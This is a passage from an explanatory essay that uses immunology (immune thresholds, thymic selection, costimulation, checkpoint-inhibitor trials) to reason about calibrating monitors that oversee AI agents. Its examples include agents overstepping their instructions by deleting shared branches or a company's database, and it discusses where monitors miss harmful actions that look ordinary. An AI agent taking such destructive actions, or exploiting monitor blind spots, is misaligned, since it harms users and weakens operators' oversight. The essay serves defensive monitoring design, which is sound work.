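A longer life can favor either a more or a less sensitive immune system, depending on how infection risk changes with age. Downie and colleagues ran their model on 298 sets of birth and death rates from 129 species, nearly all of them vertebrates. When infection risk dropped abruptly at maturity, species with longer reproductive lives did best with a less sensitive immune system. When the risk rose abruptly at maturity, they did best with a more sensitive one. Both results reversed when the risk changed gradually over life. Downie and colleagues suggest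 that this is one reason field studies of lifespan and immunity have disagreed.

A monitor with one threshold for every task will be too strict where harm is rare and too lax where harm is common, as will an animal whose immune threshold stays fixed for life. But an operator can set a separate threshold for each kind of task if there are enough labelled examples to estimate the base rates of harm.

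Metcalf and Graham also let the strength of the immune response vary in their model. A stronger response controls infection better but does more damage. The model has two good solutions: high sensitivity with a mild response, or low sensitivity with a strong one. If an immune system attacks often, each attack has to do little harm. Likewise, a monitor's threshold that suits a warning may be far too low for shutting an agent down.

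### Drawing the line between helpful and harmful microbes

An immune system has to distinguish pathogens from helpful foreign bacteria as well as from the body itself. The gut is full of these helpful bacteria, and some of them look much like dangerous ones. *Protective microbiomes can limit the evolution of host pathogen defense* (Metcalf and Koskella, 2019) models this problem for innate immunity, the body's first line of defence. Innate immunity reacts to molecules that many bacteria share, such as flagellin, a protein in the tails that bacteria swim with.

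Their model arranges microbes along a line according to how strongly they trigger the immune system. Helpful microbes mostly sit towards the weak end and harmful ones towards the strong end, with some overlap. The host attacks every microbe above a threshold. Each attack burdens the host, and attacking helpful microbes also deprives it of their benefits, which can include crowding out pathogens.

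If the two groups overlap completely, no threshold can separate them, and the host does best to attack either everything or nothing. Attacking nothing is better when the cost of the attacks plus the lost benefits exceeds the pathogen damage that the attacks would prevent. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its discussion fits the version here.)

Suppose pathogens add 0.30 to a host's mortality hazard and attacking them removes 80% of that, or 0.24. Attacking both groups adds 0.10 to the hazard, and losing some of the helpful microbes adds another 0.05. The host does better to attack, because the 0.24 removed exceeds the 0.15 added. Now suppose the helpful microbes compete with the pathogens and halve the damage the pathogens do. An attack then removes only 0.12, which is less than the 0.15 it adds, so the host does better with no defence. Metcalf and Koskella point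 out that hosts which lose their vigilance in this way may be vulnerable to new pathogens.

This version is closer to a monitor's task than telling self from pathogen is, because everything being judged is foreign and what matters is whether it does harm. A monitor that saw only the commands in the two branch deletions would face the same all-or-nothing choice.

### The smoke detector principle

Most people tolerate a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn toast, because an alarm that stayed silent in a fire would be far worse. Johnson (2013) describes this as a general principle of engineering. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies it to the body's defences, including inflammation, vomiting, pain and anxiety. If a response costs C<sub>R</sub> and fully prevents a loss of C<sub>D</sub>, the body should respond whenever the probability of danger p satisfies

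p > C<sub>R</sub> / C<sub>D</sub>.

This rule is slightly simpler than the one for monitors because C<sub>R</sub> is the same whether or not the danger is real. The two rules are nearly the same when C<sub>R</sub> is much smaller than C<sub>D</sub>.

Nesse gives the example of an animal deciding whether to flee from a noise. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and a lion's attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. The animal should flee if there is at least a 1% chance that the noise came from a lion. When the chance is exactly 1%, 99 of every 100 flights will be false alarms, even though the animal's defences are working as they should.

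The 99% figure applies only to noises at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to be lions, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all flights. Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, calculates this share for an animal with a d′ of 2 that loses 1,000 times as much from a miss as from a flight. About half of its flights would be false alarms if predators made half of all suspicious noises, and 89% would be if predators made only a tenth. So even when misses are much more harmful than false alarms, most of a well-tuned defence's alarms will be false only if danger is also fairly uncommon.

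Better discrimination helps more than Nesse suggests. In the second case, raising d′ from 2 to 4 and resetting the threshold for the better detector cuts the share of harmless noises that make the animal run from 91% to about 21%. The same increase in d′ cuts false alarms from 89% of flights to 65%, which Nesse calls a small improvement.

The principle also can't show that a particular defence is well tuned, because frequent false alarms could come from a sensible threshold, a badly chosen one or a poor detector. Nesse found no data for any biological defence on how much signals of danger overlap with harmless ones, so the claim that natural selection has set these thresholds well rests mostly on theory.

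A good alarm for rare harm will also look useless most of the time. Nesse notes that doctors can usually suppress a cough or a fever safely, because most of these responses aren't needed. But suppressing a cough after surgery can lead to pneumonia. An operator who overrides a monitor's flags will usually cause no harm either, but that is only weak evidence that the flags are worthless.

### When the alarms themselves do damage

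False alarms in the body can do serious harm and have lasting effects, although the smoke detector principle assumes they do neither. Nesse points out that a high fever can cause seizures and that severe diarrhoea can cause fatal dehydration. When a slightly stronger response could be catastrophic, the best setting is weaker than the one that would minimise average harm if the body could control its response exactly.

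An alarm can also make further alarms more likely. People who have a panic attack often react as if they had met a real danger, which makes another attack more likely. Nesse and Schulkin describe a similar process in pain. Repeated tissue damage lowers the pain threshold, which is usually useful, but the same mechanism may leave people vulnerable to chronic pain. A monitor that learned from its own unreviewed flags could have the same problem, because each false alarm would count as evidence that the agent is dangerous.

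Responding also uses up reserves. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, model an animal that repeatedly chooses between feeding and fleeing. It uses one unit of energy per step and gains two when it feeds. It dies if it feeds while a predator is present or if its energy reaches zero, and it can reproduce once it has ten units. In this model, raising the chance of a predator from 5% to 20% per step makes the best strategy slower to flee, whereas standard theory implies it should be quicker. Fleeing leaves the animal with less energy at the next step, when the danger is just as great, and it will starve if it keeps fleeing.

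The reversal occurs only if fleeing drains a reserve and the danger lasts. If the danger will soon pass, the animal should flee readily and feed later. When the model includes a constant risk of death from other causes, a moderate rise in predators makes the animal more cautious and a large rise makes it bolder.

Reviewers' time is a similar reserve. Lowering a monitor's threshold makes sense during a brief attack, because the team can catch up afterwards. If the higher risk is permanent, the same change may create a growing backlog that delays the review of real alarms. Unlike a hungry animal, though, an operator can hire more reviewers or pause the agents.

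All these models also treat the threat as fixed. Sorci, Cornet and Faivre (2013) argue in *Immune Evasion, Immunopathology and the Regulation of the Immune System* that this leaves out part of why autoimmune disease persists. Some parasitic worms suppress their host's immune system, and in mice this can protect against autoimmune disease. Other pathogens carry molecules that resemble the host's. The bacterium *Campylobacter jejuni* has one that resembles a component of human nerves, and infection with it can trigger Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Sorci and colleagues caution that there is very little direct evidence that such mimicry evolved to evade immunity. If it did, pathogens' evolution has partly created the overlap between self and pathogen, and the best threshold may change over time.

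### Cancer drugs that lower the restraint

Doctors sometimes loosen the immune system's restraint on purpose. CTLA-4 and PD-1 are immune checkpoints, receptors that hold T cells back. The drug ipilimumab blocks CTLA-4, and nivolumab blocks PD-1. Both drugs can free T cells to attack a tumour that the body had tolerated, but they can also set off attacks on healthy organs.

The CheckMate 067 trial compared the two drugs with each other and with their combination. Investigators randomly assigned 945 patients with untreated skin cancer that surgeons could not remove to one of the three treatments, and at first neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. *Final, 10-Year outcomes with nivolumab plus ipilimumab in advanced melanoma* (Wolchok, Chiarion-Sileni and colleagues, 2024) reports the final analysis, which followed patients for at least ten years. The paper's main text gives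 no percentages for severe side effects, so the last row of the table uses the four-year results, as given in *Long-Term Survival, Quality of Life, and Psychosocial Outcomes in Advanced Melanoma Patients*.

| | Both drugs | Nivolumab | Ipilimumab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 314 | 316 | 315 |
| Tumour responded to treatment | 58% | 45% | 19% |
| Median survival | 71.9 months | 36.9 months | 19.9 months |
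| Alive at 10 years | 43% | 37% | 19% |
| Had not died of melanoma at 10 years | 52% | 44% | 23% |
| Severe or life-threatening side effects (at 4 years) | 59.1% | 22.4% | 27.7% |

Wolchok and colleagues found no new kinds of side effect after the fifth year and no further deaths from treatment.

Adding ipilimumab to nivolumab looks like a move along a trade-off curve. For every 100 patients, about 13 more responded and about 37 more had severe side effects than with nivolumab alone. Six more were alive at ten years, but the trial was not designed to compare these two groups, and the survival difference could be due to chance.

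By contrast, nivolumab alone produced more than twice as many responses as ipilimumab alone, with slightly fewer severe side effects. If both drugs only loosened the same restraint by different amounts, the more effective one should have done more harm. The two drugs must therefore lie on different trade-off curves, at least at the doses in this trial.

A second trial, described in *New paradigm for stage III melanoma*, supports the same conclusion. In it, 906 patients received either nivolumab or ipilimumab after surgery to remove their melanoma. A year later, 70.5% of the nivolumab group were alive without a relapse, compared with 60.8% of the ipilimumab group. Severe side effects affected 14.4% of patients on nivolumab and 45.9% of those on ipilimumab. The gap in side effects is hard to interpret because the ipilimumab dose was more than three times the dose in CheckMate 067, but a higher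 dose doesn't explain why ipilimumab also prevented fewer relapses.

The two drugs probably differ because they remove different restraints on the immune system. *Turning Cold Tumors Into Hot Tumors*, a review, explains that blocking PD-1 revives exhausted T cells, whereas blocking CTLA-4 disrupts peripheral tolerance more broadly, including control by regulatory T cells. But the review also argues that benefits and side effects often come from the same immune activation.

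Patients who have side effects often live longer, but this is poor evidence that longer survival requires side effects. *Dynamic peripheral immune monitoring during checkpoint blockade* warns of immortal-time bias, which arises here because patients who live longer have more time to develop side effects. *Antitumor immunity and immune-related toxicity during immune checkpoint inhibition* (Shi, Li and Yan, 2026) describes an analysis of 9,521 patients who took atezolizumab, a drug that blocks PD-1's partner molecule. Mild side effects were associated with longer survival. Severe side effects were not associated with the same overall benefit, and patients with severe inflammation of the lungs or colon had shorter survival.

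The best evidence that the side effects can be separated from the attack on the tumour comes from attempts to treat the first without weakening the second. Shi and colleagues describe mouse experiments in which protecting the gut lining reduced colitis and left the drugs' effect on tumours intact, although the experiments tracked tumours only briefly. In CheckMate 067, some patients on both drugs received medicines to calm their immune systems during the first six months. From then until year ten, 59% of them avoided death from melanoma, compared with 56% of those who hadn't needed the medicines. Since doctors chose who got the medicines, this doesn't prove that calming the immune system is harmless. Shi and colleagues conclude that the side effects and the attack on the tumour overlap only partly, but that most candidate treatments haven't yet been shown to separate them for long.

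These trials count patients rather than the errors of individual immune cells, so their results can't be used to plot an ROC curve. But replacing ipilimumab with nivolumab resembles improving a monitor, while adding ipilimumab to nivolumab resembles lowering the monitor's threshold.

### What evolution can afford and an operator can't

Natural selection favors traits only for their effect on reproduction. In the example with a 20% infection risk, the threshold that maximizes the lineage's growth still leaves animals dying from missed infections and from self-attack in nearly equal numbers. Suffering that doesn't affect reproduction has no influence on where the threshold evolves, and disease in old age has very little. The immune system's threshold is therefore a poor guide to what patients would want, and a worse guide to what an operator should choose.

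An operator has to weigh losses that fall on different people, such as the user whose work stops and the stranger whose password leaks. It should state openly how heavily it weighs a missed threat against a false alarm, so that those people can object. Immune thresholds also evolved through an enormous number of deaths, whereas an operator needs a reasonable estimate before the first serious miss.

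The difference matters most for harm that an operator couldn't survive, because an operator has only one company, whereas a species can lose many of its members every year and still thrive. Minimising the average cost works when losses are small enough to even out over time. Suppose the monitor with d′ = 3 watches a million actions a day at its lowest-cost threshold and misses 23 of the 100 harmful ones. If 1 in 10,000 harmful actions would ruin the company when missed, the chance of ruin within a year is about 57%.

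In this case the operator should start from the largest chance of ruin it will accept. Keeping that chance to 1% a year would require a recall of about 99.7%. The monitor with d′ = 3 could reach that recall only by flagging about 41% of harmless actions. A monitor with d′ = 4 would still have to flag 11%, or roughly 110,000 a day, which is more than any review team could handle. It would be far cheaper to make the ruinous action impossible, for example by keeping a backup that the agent has no permission to delete. With such a backup, PocketOS could have absorbed the loss of its database, and the ordinary cost rule could then have set the threshold.

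## Teaching a monitor what ordinary behaviour looks like

Every threshold discussed so far depends on how a monitor scores harmless activity. An operator can learn those scores only by running the monitor on examples, and no collection of examples will cover everything an agent might legitimately do. The testing of T cells has the same limit. The thymus tests each T cell against the body's own peptides for about two days, and in that time the cell meets only a fraction of them.

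### How the thymus selects T cells

Two reviews, *Aire and Fezf2 Shape the Medullary Thymic Epithelial Cell Immunopeptidome* and *AIRE's Complex Role Beyond Promiscuous Gene Expression*, describe the order of events:

1. A young T cell assembles its receptor at random. In the cortex, the outer part of the thymus, other cells show it self peptides on carrier proteins called MHC molecules.
2. If the receptor barely binds to these, the T cell dies. If it binds moderately, the cell lives. This step, positive selection, removes T cells that could never read what other cells display.
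3. The survivors move to the medulla, the inner part of the thymus. Cells there make proteins that otherwise belong to particular organs, such as the liver or the pancreas. A gene called AIRE switches on many of them.
4. If the receptor binds strongly to a self peptide in the medulla, the T cell usually dies. This is negative selection. Some strongly binding cells become regulatory T cells instead.
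5. The remaining T cells enter the bloodstream.

Negative selection reduces false alarms but does not prevent misses. A T cell that recognised nothing would pass it, and so would a monitor that never raised a flag.

### Learning from a tenth of self

Meyer, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Central T cell tolerance from sparse peptide sampling*, modelled negative selection as a series of random draws. Let T be the share of the thymus's display that a T cell would bind strongly, with common peptides counting for more than rare ones. Each draw has a chance of 1 − T of missing all of those peptides, so the cell survives k draws with probability

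(1 − T)<sup>k</sup>.

A T cell that binds 0.1% of the display has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 draws but only a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000. A cell that binds 0.001% of the display has a 95% chance of surviving 5,000 draws. Selection therefore mainly removes the T cells that would do the most damage.

Suppose half of all young T cells bind 0.1% of the peptides displayed in the thymus, the other half bind 0.001%, and the rest of the body displays peptides in the same proportions. Before selection, the average T cell would react to about 0.05% of what the body displays. After 5,000 draws, the average survivor would react to about 0.0017%, which is 97% less.

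Real T cells probably get many more draws. Meyer and colleagues estimate that a T cell touches about 240 cells in the medulla, each displaying between 100 and 3,000 different peptides. Over two days, the T cell would meet 20,000 to 200,000 different self peptides, out of the roughly 426,000 that one common type of MHC molecule can display.

Their main finding is that sampling 10% of self peptides is enough to avoid reactivity to 90% of the self that T cells meet outside the thymus. Sampling 5% of self peptides cut the average surviving T cell's self-reactivity by more than 80%, sampling 14% cut it by 92%, and sampling 23% cut it by more than 95%. A typical self peptide could bind 1,632 of the 64 million possible receptors in the model before selection and could still bind 107 afterwards, so these figures don't mean that 90% of self peptides are completely safe.

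The result depends on two conditions that also apply to machine learning.

**Training has to resemble deployment.** Peptides that are common in the body should also be common in the thymus, so that T cells that would attack them are caught there. Meyer and colleagues estimated how common each peptide is from gene activity, and found a correlation of 0.76 between the thymus and 29 other tissues. Only 0.6% of the body's peptides were missing from the thymus. When they gave every peptide in the model thymus the same weight, the benefit of selection fell by 5–20%, and when they shuffled the weights at random, it fell by 10–30%.

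**Similar items have to share outcomes.** A T cell typically binds about 1,000 related peptides, and meeting any self peptide among them is enough to remove it, even if it never meets the one it would attack most strongly. Self peptides also resemble one another. A receptor that best fits one self peptide can bind an average of 44 others, compared with 12 if self peptides were scattered at random. When Meyer and colleagues made each T cell bind only one peptide, selection gave almost no protection.

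The model removes 35–70% of self-reactive receptors, which is close to independent earlier estimates of 37–75%. Its weakest part is probably its method for predicting which peptides a receptor can bind, because that method is based on data from only 25 starting peptides. The December 2025 preprint *Sparse, random sampling is sufficient for central tolerance* reports an AUROC of only about 0.70 for the method. The model also treats a T cell's encounters as random draws, although real encounters may follow a pattern.

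### What happens when part of self is missing

People with autoimmune polyglandular syndrome type 1 (APS1) have a faulty AIRE gene. When researchers disabled the gene in mice, cells in the medulla of the thymus stopped using more than 3,000 other genes, and the mice developed a similar disease. T cells that would attack the proteins those genes encode can then leave the thymus without encountering them. In people, APS1 typically damages the parathyroid and adrenal glands and can also affect the liver, skin and pancreas.

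Meyer and colleagues removed the human versions of these genes from their model thymus, which then lost 15% of its peptides, and left the rest of the body unchanged. The peptides that surviving T cells could attack were 1.6 times as abundant in the organs that APS1 affects as in other organs. A separate survey had identified 21 proteins that patients' immune systems attack. In the model, 19 of the 21 were targets of T cells whose chance of survival had risen by at least half. Each protein contains many peptides, so a random set of proteins would also have scored fairly well, but the match was better than chance would usually produce (P = 0.03).

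A monitor's false alarms can cluster in the same way. Suppose the harmless runs that an operator collects include no database migrations, which make up 1 in 1,000 of the agent's real runs. The finished monitor flags half of all migrations and 0.05% of everything else. Its overall false-alarm rate is only 0.1%, but it stops half of the database team's migrations. The operator can't see this in the overall rate, and so has to count false alarms separately for each kind of task.

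### The dispute over whether self can be learned

In *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance*, Mora and Walczak (2023) doubt that negative selection does as much as textbooks suggest. They cite experiments that found abundant self-reactive T cells in the blood of healthy people. Another study they describe compared the receptors of T cells dying in the thymus with those of mature T cells from the spleen. If the receptor determines whether a T cell survives, the two groups' receptors should differ, but the study's classifiers couldn't distinguish individual receptors from the two groups.

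Mora and Walczak point out weaknesses in this evidence. Some of the cells may have been dying for other reasons, and the study sequenced the two halves of each receptor separately. But researchers still struggle to link cell death in the thymus to the loss of T cells that recognise particular self peptides, according to a more recent review, *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire*.

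Mora and Walczak also question whether T cells can generalise. They cite an estimate that each T cell meets only about 7,000 self peptides, or 2–10% of the total. That might be enough if self peptides had some general feature that foreign ones lacked, but two studies that looked for such a feature found very little.

*How different are self and nonself?* (Mayer, Russo and colleagues, 2022) compared short peptides from human proteins with peptides from viruses, bacteria and parasites. Both sets followed nearly the same statistical patterns. A classifier based on those patterns could flag most viral peptides only by also flagging almost as large a share of human ones. The researchers then set it to flag only the one foreign peptide in a thousand that looked least human. With ten human peptides for every foreign one, about half of its flags were still wrong.

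They conclude that T cells have to memorise self. Human proteins contain about 10<sup>7</sup> of the nearly 10<sup>12</sup> possible peptides of nine units, and T cells can attack any of the others. Some of those closely resemble self, since more than 1% of viral peptides differ from a human peptide by a single unit. In ordinary machine learning, memorising the training examples this closely would be overfitting, a serious fault. It works for T cells because self is a fixed and finite list.

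In *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?* (2020), Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues first tried negative selection on languages. They generated every possible six-character detector and deleted those that matched any of 500 short strings of English, about a page of text. The surviving detectors responded more to Xhosa, a South African language, than to English they hadn't seen. This worked only when a match required an intermediate number of adjacent letters. If detectors had to match all six, selection didn't reduce their response to unseen English. If one letter was enough, they responded to both languages equally, and selection often deleted them all.

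Peptides were much harder. Human and HIV peptides resembled each other more than modern and medieval English do, and training on a random sample of self barely helped. But Wortel and colleagues got substantially better results when they chose training peptides that overlapped little with each other. Favouring peptides with rare building blocks worked too. Mora and Walczak cite this study as evidence that self can't be learned. That is true for the random samples, but they leave out the results from carefully chosen peptides. Nobody has yet shown that the thymus chooses its peptides this way.

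Meyer and colleagues agree with Mora and Walczak that negative selection lets many self-reactive T cells through, and that peripheral tolerance has to deal with them. Both groups also find a role for quorum sensing, in which T cells attack only if enough of them respond.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from asking different questions. Meyer and colleagues ask whether T cells trained on some self peptides will spare the rest, which concerns false alarms, while Mayer and colleagues ask whether general features can separate self from foreign, which also concerns misses. If viral peptides closely resemble self, training that protects unseen self peptides could also protect some viruses. In Meyer and colleagues' model, almost all the receptors that could bind random peptides survived training. This is only partly reassuring, because viral peptides are much closer to self than random ones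 are. Meyer and colleagues list this kind of overgeneralising as an open problem.

Mora and Walczak argue that a T cell has to meet every self peptide it might attack, because no general rule can cover the ones it hasn't met. Meyer and colleagues argue that meeting a similar one is usually enough. They also think that T cells meet at least three times as many peptides as the estimate of 7,000. Directly measuring which peptides the thymus displays would help settle both points, but current methods need far more cells than researchers can usually obtain.

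A monitor can't memorise all of an agent's legitimate work, because there is no finite list of it. It has to generalise from examples, which works only if similar cases have the same outcome. The two branch deletions look similar but have different outcomes, and the monitor can't tell them apart unless it also reads the user's request. Choosing what the monitor reads can therefore matter more than collecting more examples.

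### Calibrating a monitor on harmless runs

The operator should begin with runs from the setting where the monitor will be used, with the same agents, tools and kinds of user. Runs from a public benchmark are a poor substitute, because if they differ from runs in that setting, false alarms can exceed their certified limit, as happened with Gao's prompt-injection monitors.

Someone then has to check that the runs are harmless. If 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, a collection of 3,000 unreviewed runs has about a 26% chance of containing at least one. If the operator sets the threshold just above the highest score in the collection, a single harmful run can raise it enough that the monitor ignores similar runs. Reviewers can catch the mistakes that would move the threshold most by reading only the few dozen runs with the highest scores.

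#### Including rare but legitimate work

The formula for a T cell's survival also gives the chance that a random collection of runs will contain no examples of a task. If the task makes up 0.1% of all runs, a collection of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a collection of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance.

Those figures assume that the task could turn up at any time. Even a large collection from the first two weeks of March will contain no year-end accounting. The operator should therefore ask each team which unusual jobs it does, such as restoring a backup or shutting down an old service, and collect examples of each. Harmless runs that look harmful, such as one in which the user really did want four shared branches deleted, are especially useful.

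Wortel and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor may learn more from varied examples than from near-copies of common ones, though their detectors were far simpler than a language model. The extra examples also distort the overall false-alarm rate. If migrations make up 10% of the collection but 0.1% of real work, the operator has to weight them at 0.1% when estimating the overall rate.

#### Setting the threshold and bounding the false-alarm rate

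The operator should divide the runs into three batches:

- The first is for building the monitor, which includes writing its instructions and fixing the false alarms it raises.
- The second is for setting the threshold, with the safety margin described earlier.
- The third is for measuring the false-alarm rate, and nobody should look at it until the threshold is final.

Runs from the same project should stay in the same batch. Otherwise the final test will contain near-copies of the monitor's training examples, and the result will look too good.

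Suppose the monitor raises no alarms on the n runs in the third batch. The calculation behind Gao's minimum of 59 cases then gives an upper 95% bound on the false-alarm rate of about

3 / n.

The bound rises if there are some alarms:

| Alarms in the third batch | Upper 95% bound | With 1,000 runs | With 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 0.47% | 0.16% |
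| 3 | 7.8 / n | 0.78% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 1.70% | 0.57% |

A run counts as one alarm if the monitor flags any action in it.

The bound is valid only if the runs are independent. If 3,000 runs come from 30 scheduled jobs that each ran 100 times, the operator may learn little more from them than from 30 independent runs, and 30 clean runs give a bound of only about 10%.

The overall bound also gives little information about rare tasks. If 6 of the 3,000 runs are migrations and none raises an alarm, the false-alarm rate for migrations could still be as high as 39%. Lowering that bound to 10% takes 29 migrations without an alarm.

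If the operator adjusts the monitor after a disappointing result, the next test needs new runs. The old batch no longer gives a fair bound, because the operator has fitted the monitor to it.

### Negative selection in computer security

*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) turned negative selection into an algorithm for detecting changes to files, such as those a virus makes. The algorithm looked for anything that wasn't part of the original file, whereas most virus scanners looked for known viruses. Somayaji's *Learning from the Immune System* describes this work as the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer system.

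The algorithm divides the protected data into short strings, which count as self. It then generates random strings, throws away any that match self, and keeps the rest as detectors. If a detector later matches a string in the protected data, the data must have changed.

In one example, the protected strings include 1000, 1001 and 0011. The algorithm generates the random strings 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. It discards 1000 and 1001 because they match protected strings, and keeps 0111 and 0101 as detectors. If 0011 later changes to 0111, the detector 0111 matches it and raises an alarm.

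Exact matches are very rare in longer strings, so Forrest and colleagues counted two strings as a match if they agreed in enough adjacent positions. In their main experiments, strings of 32 bits had to agree in at least 8 adjacent bits, which two random strings do about 5% of the time. With this rule, 46 detectors should catch a random change about 90% of the time. When the protected data contained 128 strings, the detectors caught 84% of changes.

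The number of random candidate strings needed to make the detectors grows exponentially with the number of protected strings. A candidate can become a detector only if it matches no protected string, which happens with probability (1 − 0.05)<sup>N</sup>, where N is the number of protected strings. For 8 protected strings, Forrest and colleagues needed about 69 candidates to get 46 detectors. For 128, they needed about 35,000. By the same formula, 256 protected strings would require about 24 million.

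A stricter matching rule avoids this explosion, as Forrest and colleagues pointed out, but each detector then matches fewer strings. If two random strings matched only 1 time in 128, about 800 candidates would be enough to protect 128 strings, but the system would need roughly 300 detectors instead of 46. A similar trade-off applies to T cells, because a receptor that binds more peptides covers more threats but is less likely to survive selection.

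#### Testing the idea on a real network

Hofmeyr and Forrest applied negative selection to a network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico in *Immunity by Design*. *Artificial Immune Systems* (Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin, 2010) calls the system LISYS. It defined self as normal connections, each described by the two computers involved and the service they used. The system generated detectors at random and deleted any that matched a connection during an initial trial period.

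Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded normal traffic for 50 days. They trained the system on the first 43 days and tested it on the last 7. That week contained about 183,000 connections, among them 137 legitimate combinations of computers and service that had never appeared in training. These caused the false alarms:

| Version of the system | False alarms per day | Share of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at the first match | 74 | 0.28% |
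| Alarm only after repeated matches | 8 | 0.03% |
| Repeated matches, and a person must confirm alarms | 4 | 0.015% |

Hofmeyr and Forrest considered four false alarms a day extremely good compared with other systems of the time. Their system also detected at least seven of eight intrusions. Seven of the eight were recordings of real incidents on the network. However, they had removed web servers and some other machines from the data because those machines constantly contact new computers and have no stable pattern. A working monitor can't skip the parts of a network where normal behaviour is hard to define. New legitimate connections also kept appearing every day in the remaining traffic, even after six weeks of training.

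#### Gaps and other problems

Deleting detectors that match self can leave gaps, which Hofmeyr and Forrest call holes. For example, suppose detectors and strings are three bits long, and a detector matches a string when they agree in at least two adjacent positions. If 010 and 111 both belong to self, no detector can ever catch 011. Any detector that matches 011 must begin with 01, and so also match 010, or end with 11, and so also match 111. The algorithm deletes it in either case. More training doesn't fill such gaps and can create new ones.

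Hofmeyr and Forrest reduced the problem by having each computer rearrange the bits in its own random order before matching, so different computers had different gaps. With this change, the system detected all eight intrusions instead of seven. They compare the random orders to MHC molecules, which vary between people, so one person's immune system may detect a virus that another's can't. Meyer and colleagues suggest that sparse sampling in the thymus has a similar benefit. If every T cell were exposed to all of a person's self peptides, people with the same self peptides would have the same gaps, and pathogens could evolve to exploit them.

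Greensmith and colleagues list three further problems, citing work by Kim and Bentley and a theoretical analysis by Stibor and colleagues. The number of detectors needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of features used to describe each event. The basic algorithm learns what is normal only once, so it falls out of date as ordinary behaviour changes. It can also raise so many false alarms that the system becomes unusable. Greensmith and colleagues conclude that negative selection suits only small problems in which normal behaviour is limited and unlikely to change.

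That description doesn't fit AI agents, whose runs can contain thousands of words and whose tasks differ from one user to the next. A language model doesn't need random detectors because it has already learned a great deal about what commands do. But legitimate work missing from the training data, which caused most of LISYS's false alarms, is still a problem.

### Why unusual does not mean harmful

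Negative selection can only teach a detector what is familiar. The 137 new connections in LISYS's test week were all unfamiliar but harmless. A pollen allergy is the same mistake in the immune system, which correctly identifies pollen as foreign but attacks it even though it is harmless.

Unusual behaviour is still evidence of harm if it is more common in harmful runs, but most unusual runs may be harmless. Suppose 1% of harmless runs and 50% of harmful runs look unusual, and 1 run in 10,000 is harmful. An unusual run is then about 50 times as likely to be harmful as a run picked at random, but only about 1 unusual run in 200 is harmful. The monitor would also miss the half of harmful runs that look ordinary.

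Overreach will often look ordinary, as the branch deletion does. A monitor that scores runs by their distance from normal will give a low anomaly score to a familiar command with one wrong target, whereas T cells can react to a cancer peptide that differs from one of the body's own by a single amino acid.

To address this problem, some immunologists have proposed that the immune system reacts to signs of damage rather than to foreignness. A monitor can likewise look for harm directly, by checking what an action would destroy or expose and whether the user agreed to it. Operators can still measure how unusual each run is to choose which ones people should read. If a reviewer finds an unusual run legitimate, the operator can add it to the next collection of harmless runs so that the monitor is less likely to flag similar work.

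## Requiring a second signal before blocking

A T cell that binds a matching peptide usually needs a second signal from the cell displaying the peptide before it attacks, a requirement called costimulation. A monitor can follow a similar rule and block an action only when two checks both flag it. The benefit depends on whether the second check adds evidence that the first one lacked.

### Costimulation and anergy

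Peter Bretscher and Melvin Cohn proposed the two-signal model about half a century ago. Bretscher (2019) writes in *The history of the two‐signal model of lymphocyte activation* that they wanted a minimal account of what switches mature immune cells on or off that would also explain peripheral tolerance.

A T cell gets the first signal when its receptor binds to a peptide displayed by another cell. The displaying cell is often a dendritic cell, which collects material from the body's tissues and shows it to T cells. The T cell gets the second signal when proteins such as CD80 and CD86 on the displaying cell bind to another of its receptors, CD28. *Overlooked Mechanisms in Type 1 Diabetes Etiology* explains that this second signal doesn't depend on which peptide is displayed.

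If the second signal doesn't follow the first within a limited time, the T cell becomes unresponsive or dies, according to *NDRG1 is induced by antigen-receptor signaling*. Immunologists call the unresponsive state anergy. In the original experiments, described in *Mechanisms That Regulate Peripheral Immune Responses to Control Organ-Specific Autoimmunity*, researchers triggered the receptors of mouse helper T cells in a dish without stimulating CD28. The cells failed to release IL-2, a protein that drives T cells to multiply, and their growth stalled. *Biomechanics of T Cell Dysfunctions in Chronic Diseases* notes that anergy lasts, so an anergic T cell still fails to multiply when it later meets the same peptide with full costimulation.

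Requiring a second signal can also cause misses. Tumours tend to carry few costimulatory proteins and many proteins that restrain T cells, so a T cell that correctly recognises a tumour may become unresponsive (anergic) instead of attacking it.

A monitor that copied anergy would stop responding to any pattern whose first alarm went unconfirmed. That would prevent some repeated false alarms, but one unconfirmed alarm is weak evidence that the next will be false. The monitor could then fail to respond to much stronger evidence later.

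### Danger theory and its critics

Immunologists have long disagreed about what makes a dendritic cell supply the second signal. In 1989 Charles Janeway proposed that dendritic cells respond to molecular patterns that microbes share and human cells lack. Greensmith and colleagues point out that this explains why vaccines need adjuvants, which in this account contain fragments of bacteria. The foreign protein in a vaccine provides only the first signal, so the adjuvant has to prompt the second. But harmless gut bacteria carry the same patterns, and the body tolerates them.

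Polly Matzinger's danger theory, published in 1994, holds that the second signal comes from the body's own injured cells. A cell that dies unexpectedly spills its contents, and a dendritic cell that detects them activates T cells. A cell that dies in the normal, orderly way doesn't spill its contents, and a dendritic cell that collects its remains makes T cells tolerant. Pradeu and Cooper (2012), in *The danger theory*, compare its predictions with those of the two older theories:

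| What the immune system meets | Self–nonself theory | Janeway's theory | Danger theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self, not dangerous | No response | No response | No response |
| Self, dangerous | No response | No response | Response |
| Foreign, no microbial pattern, not dangerous | Response | No response | No response |
| Foreign, microbial pattern, not dangerous | Response | Response | No response |
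| Foreign, no microbial pattern, dangerous | Response | No response | Response |
| Foreign, microbial pattern, dangerous | Response | Response | Response |

Gut bacteria belong in the fourth row, where only danger theory predicts tolerance.

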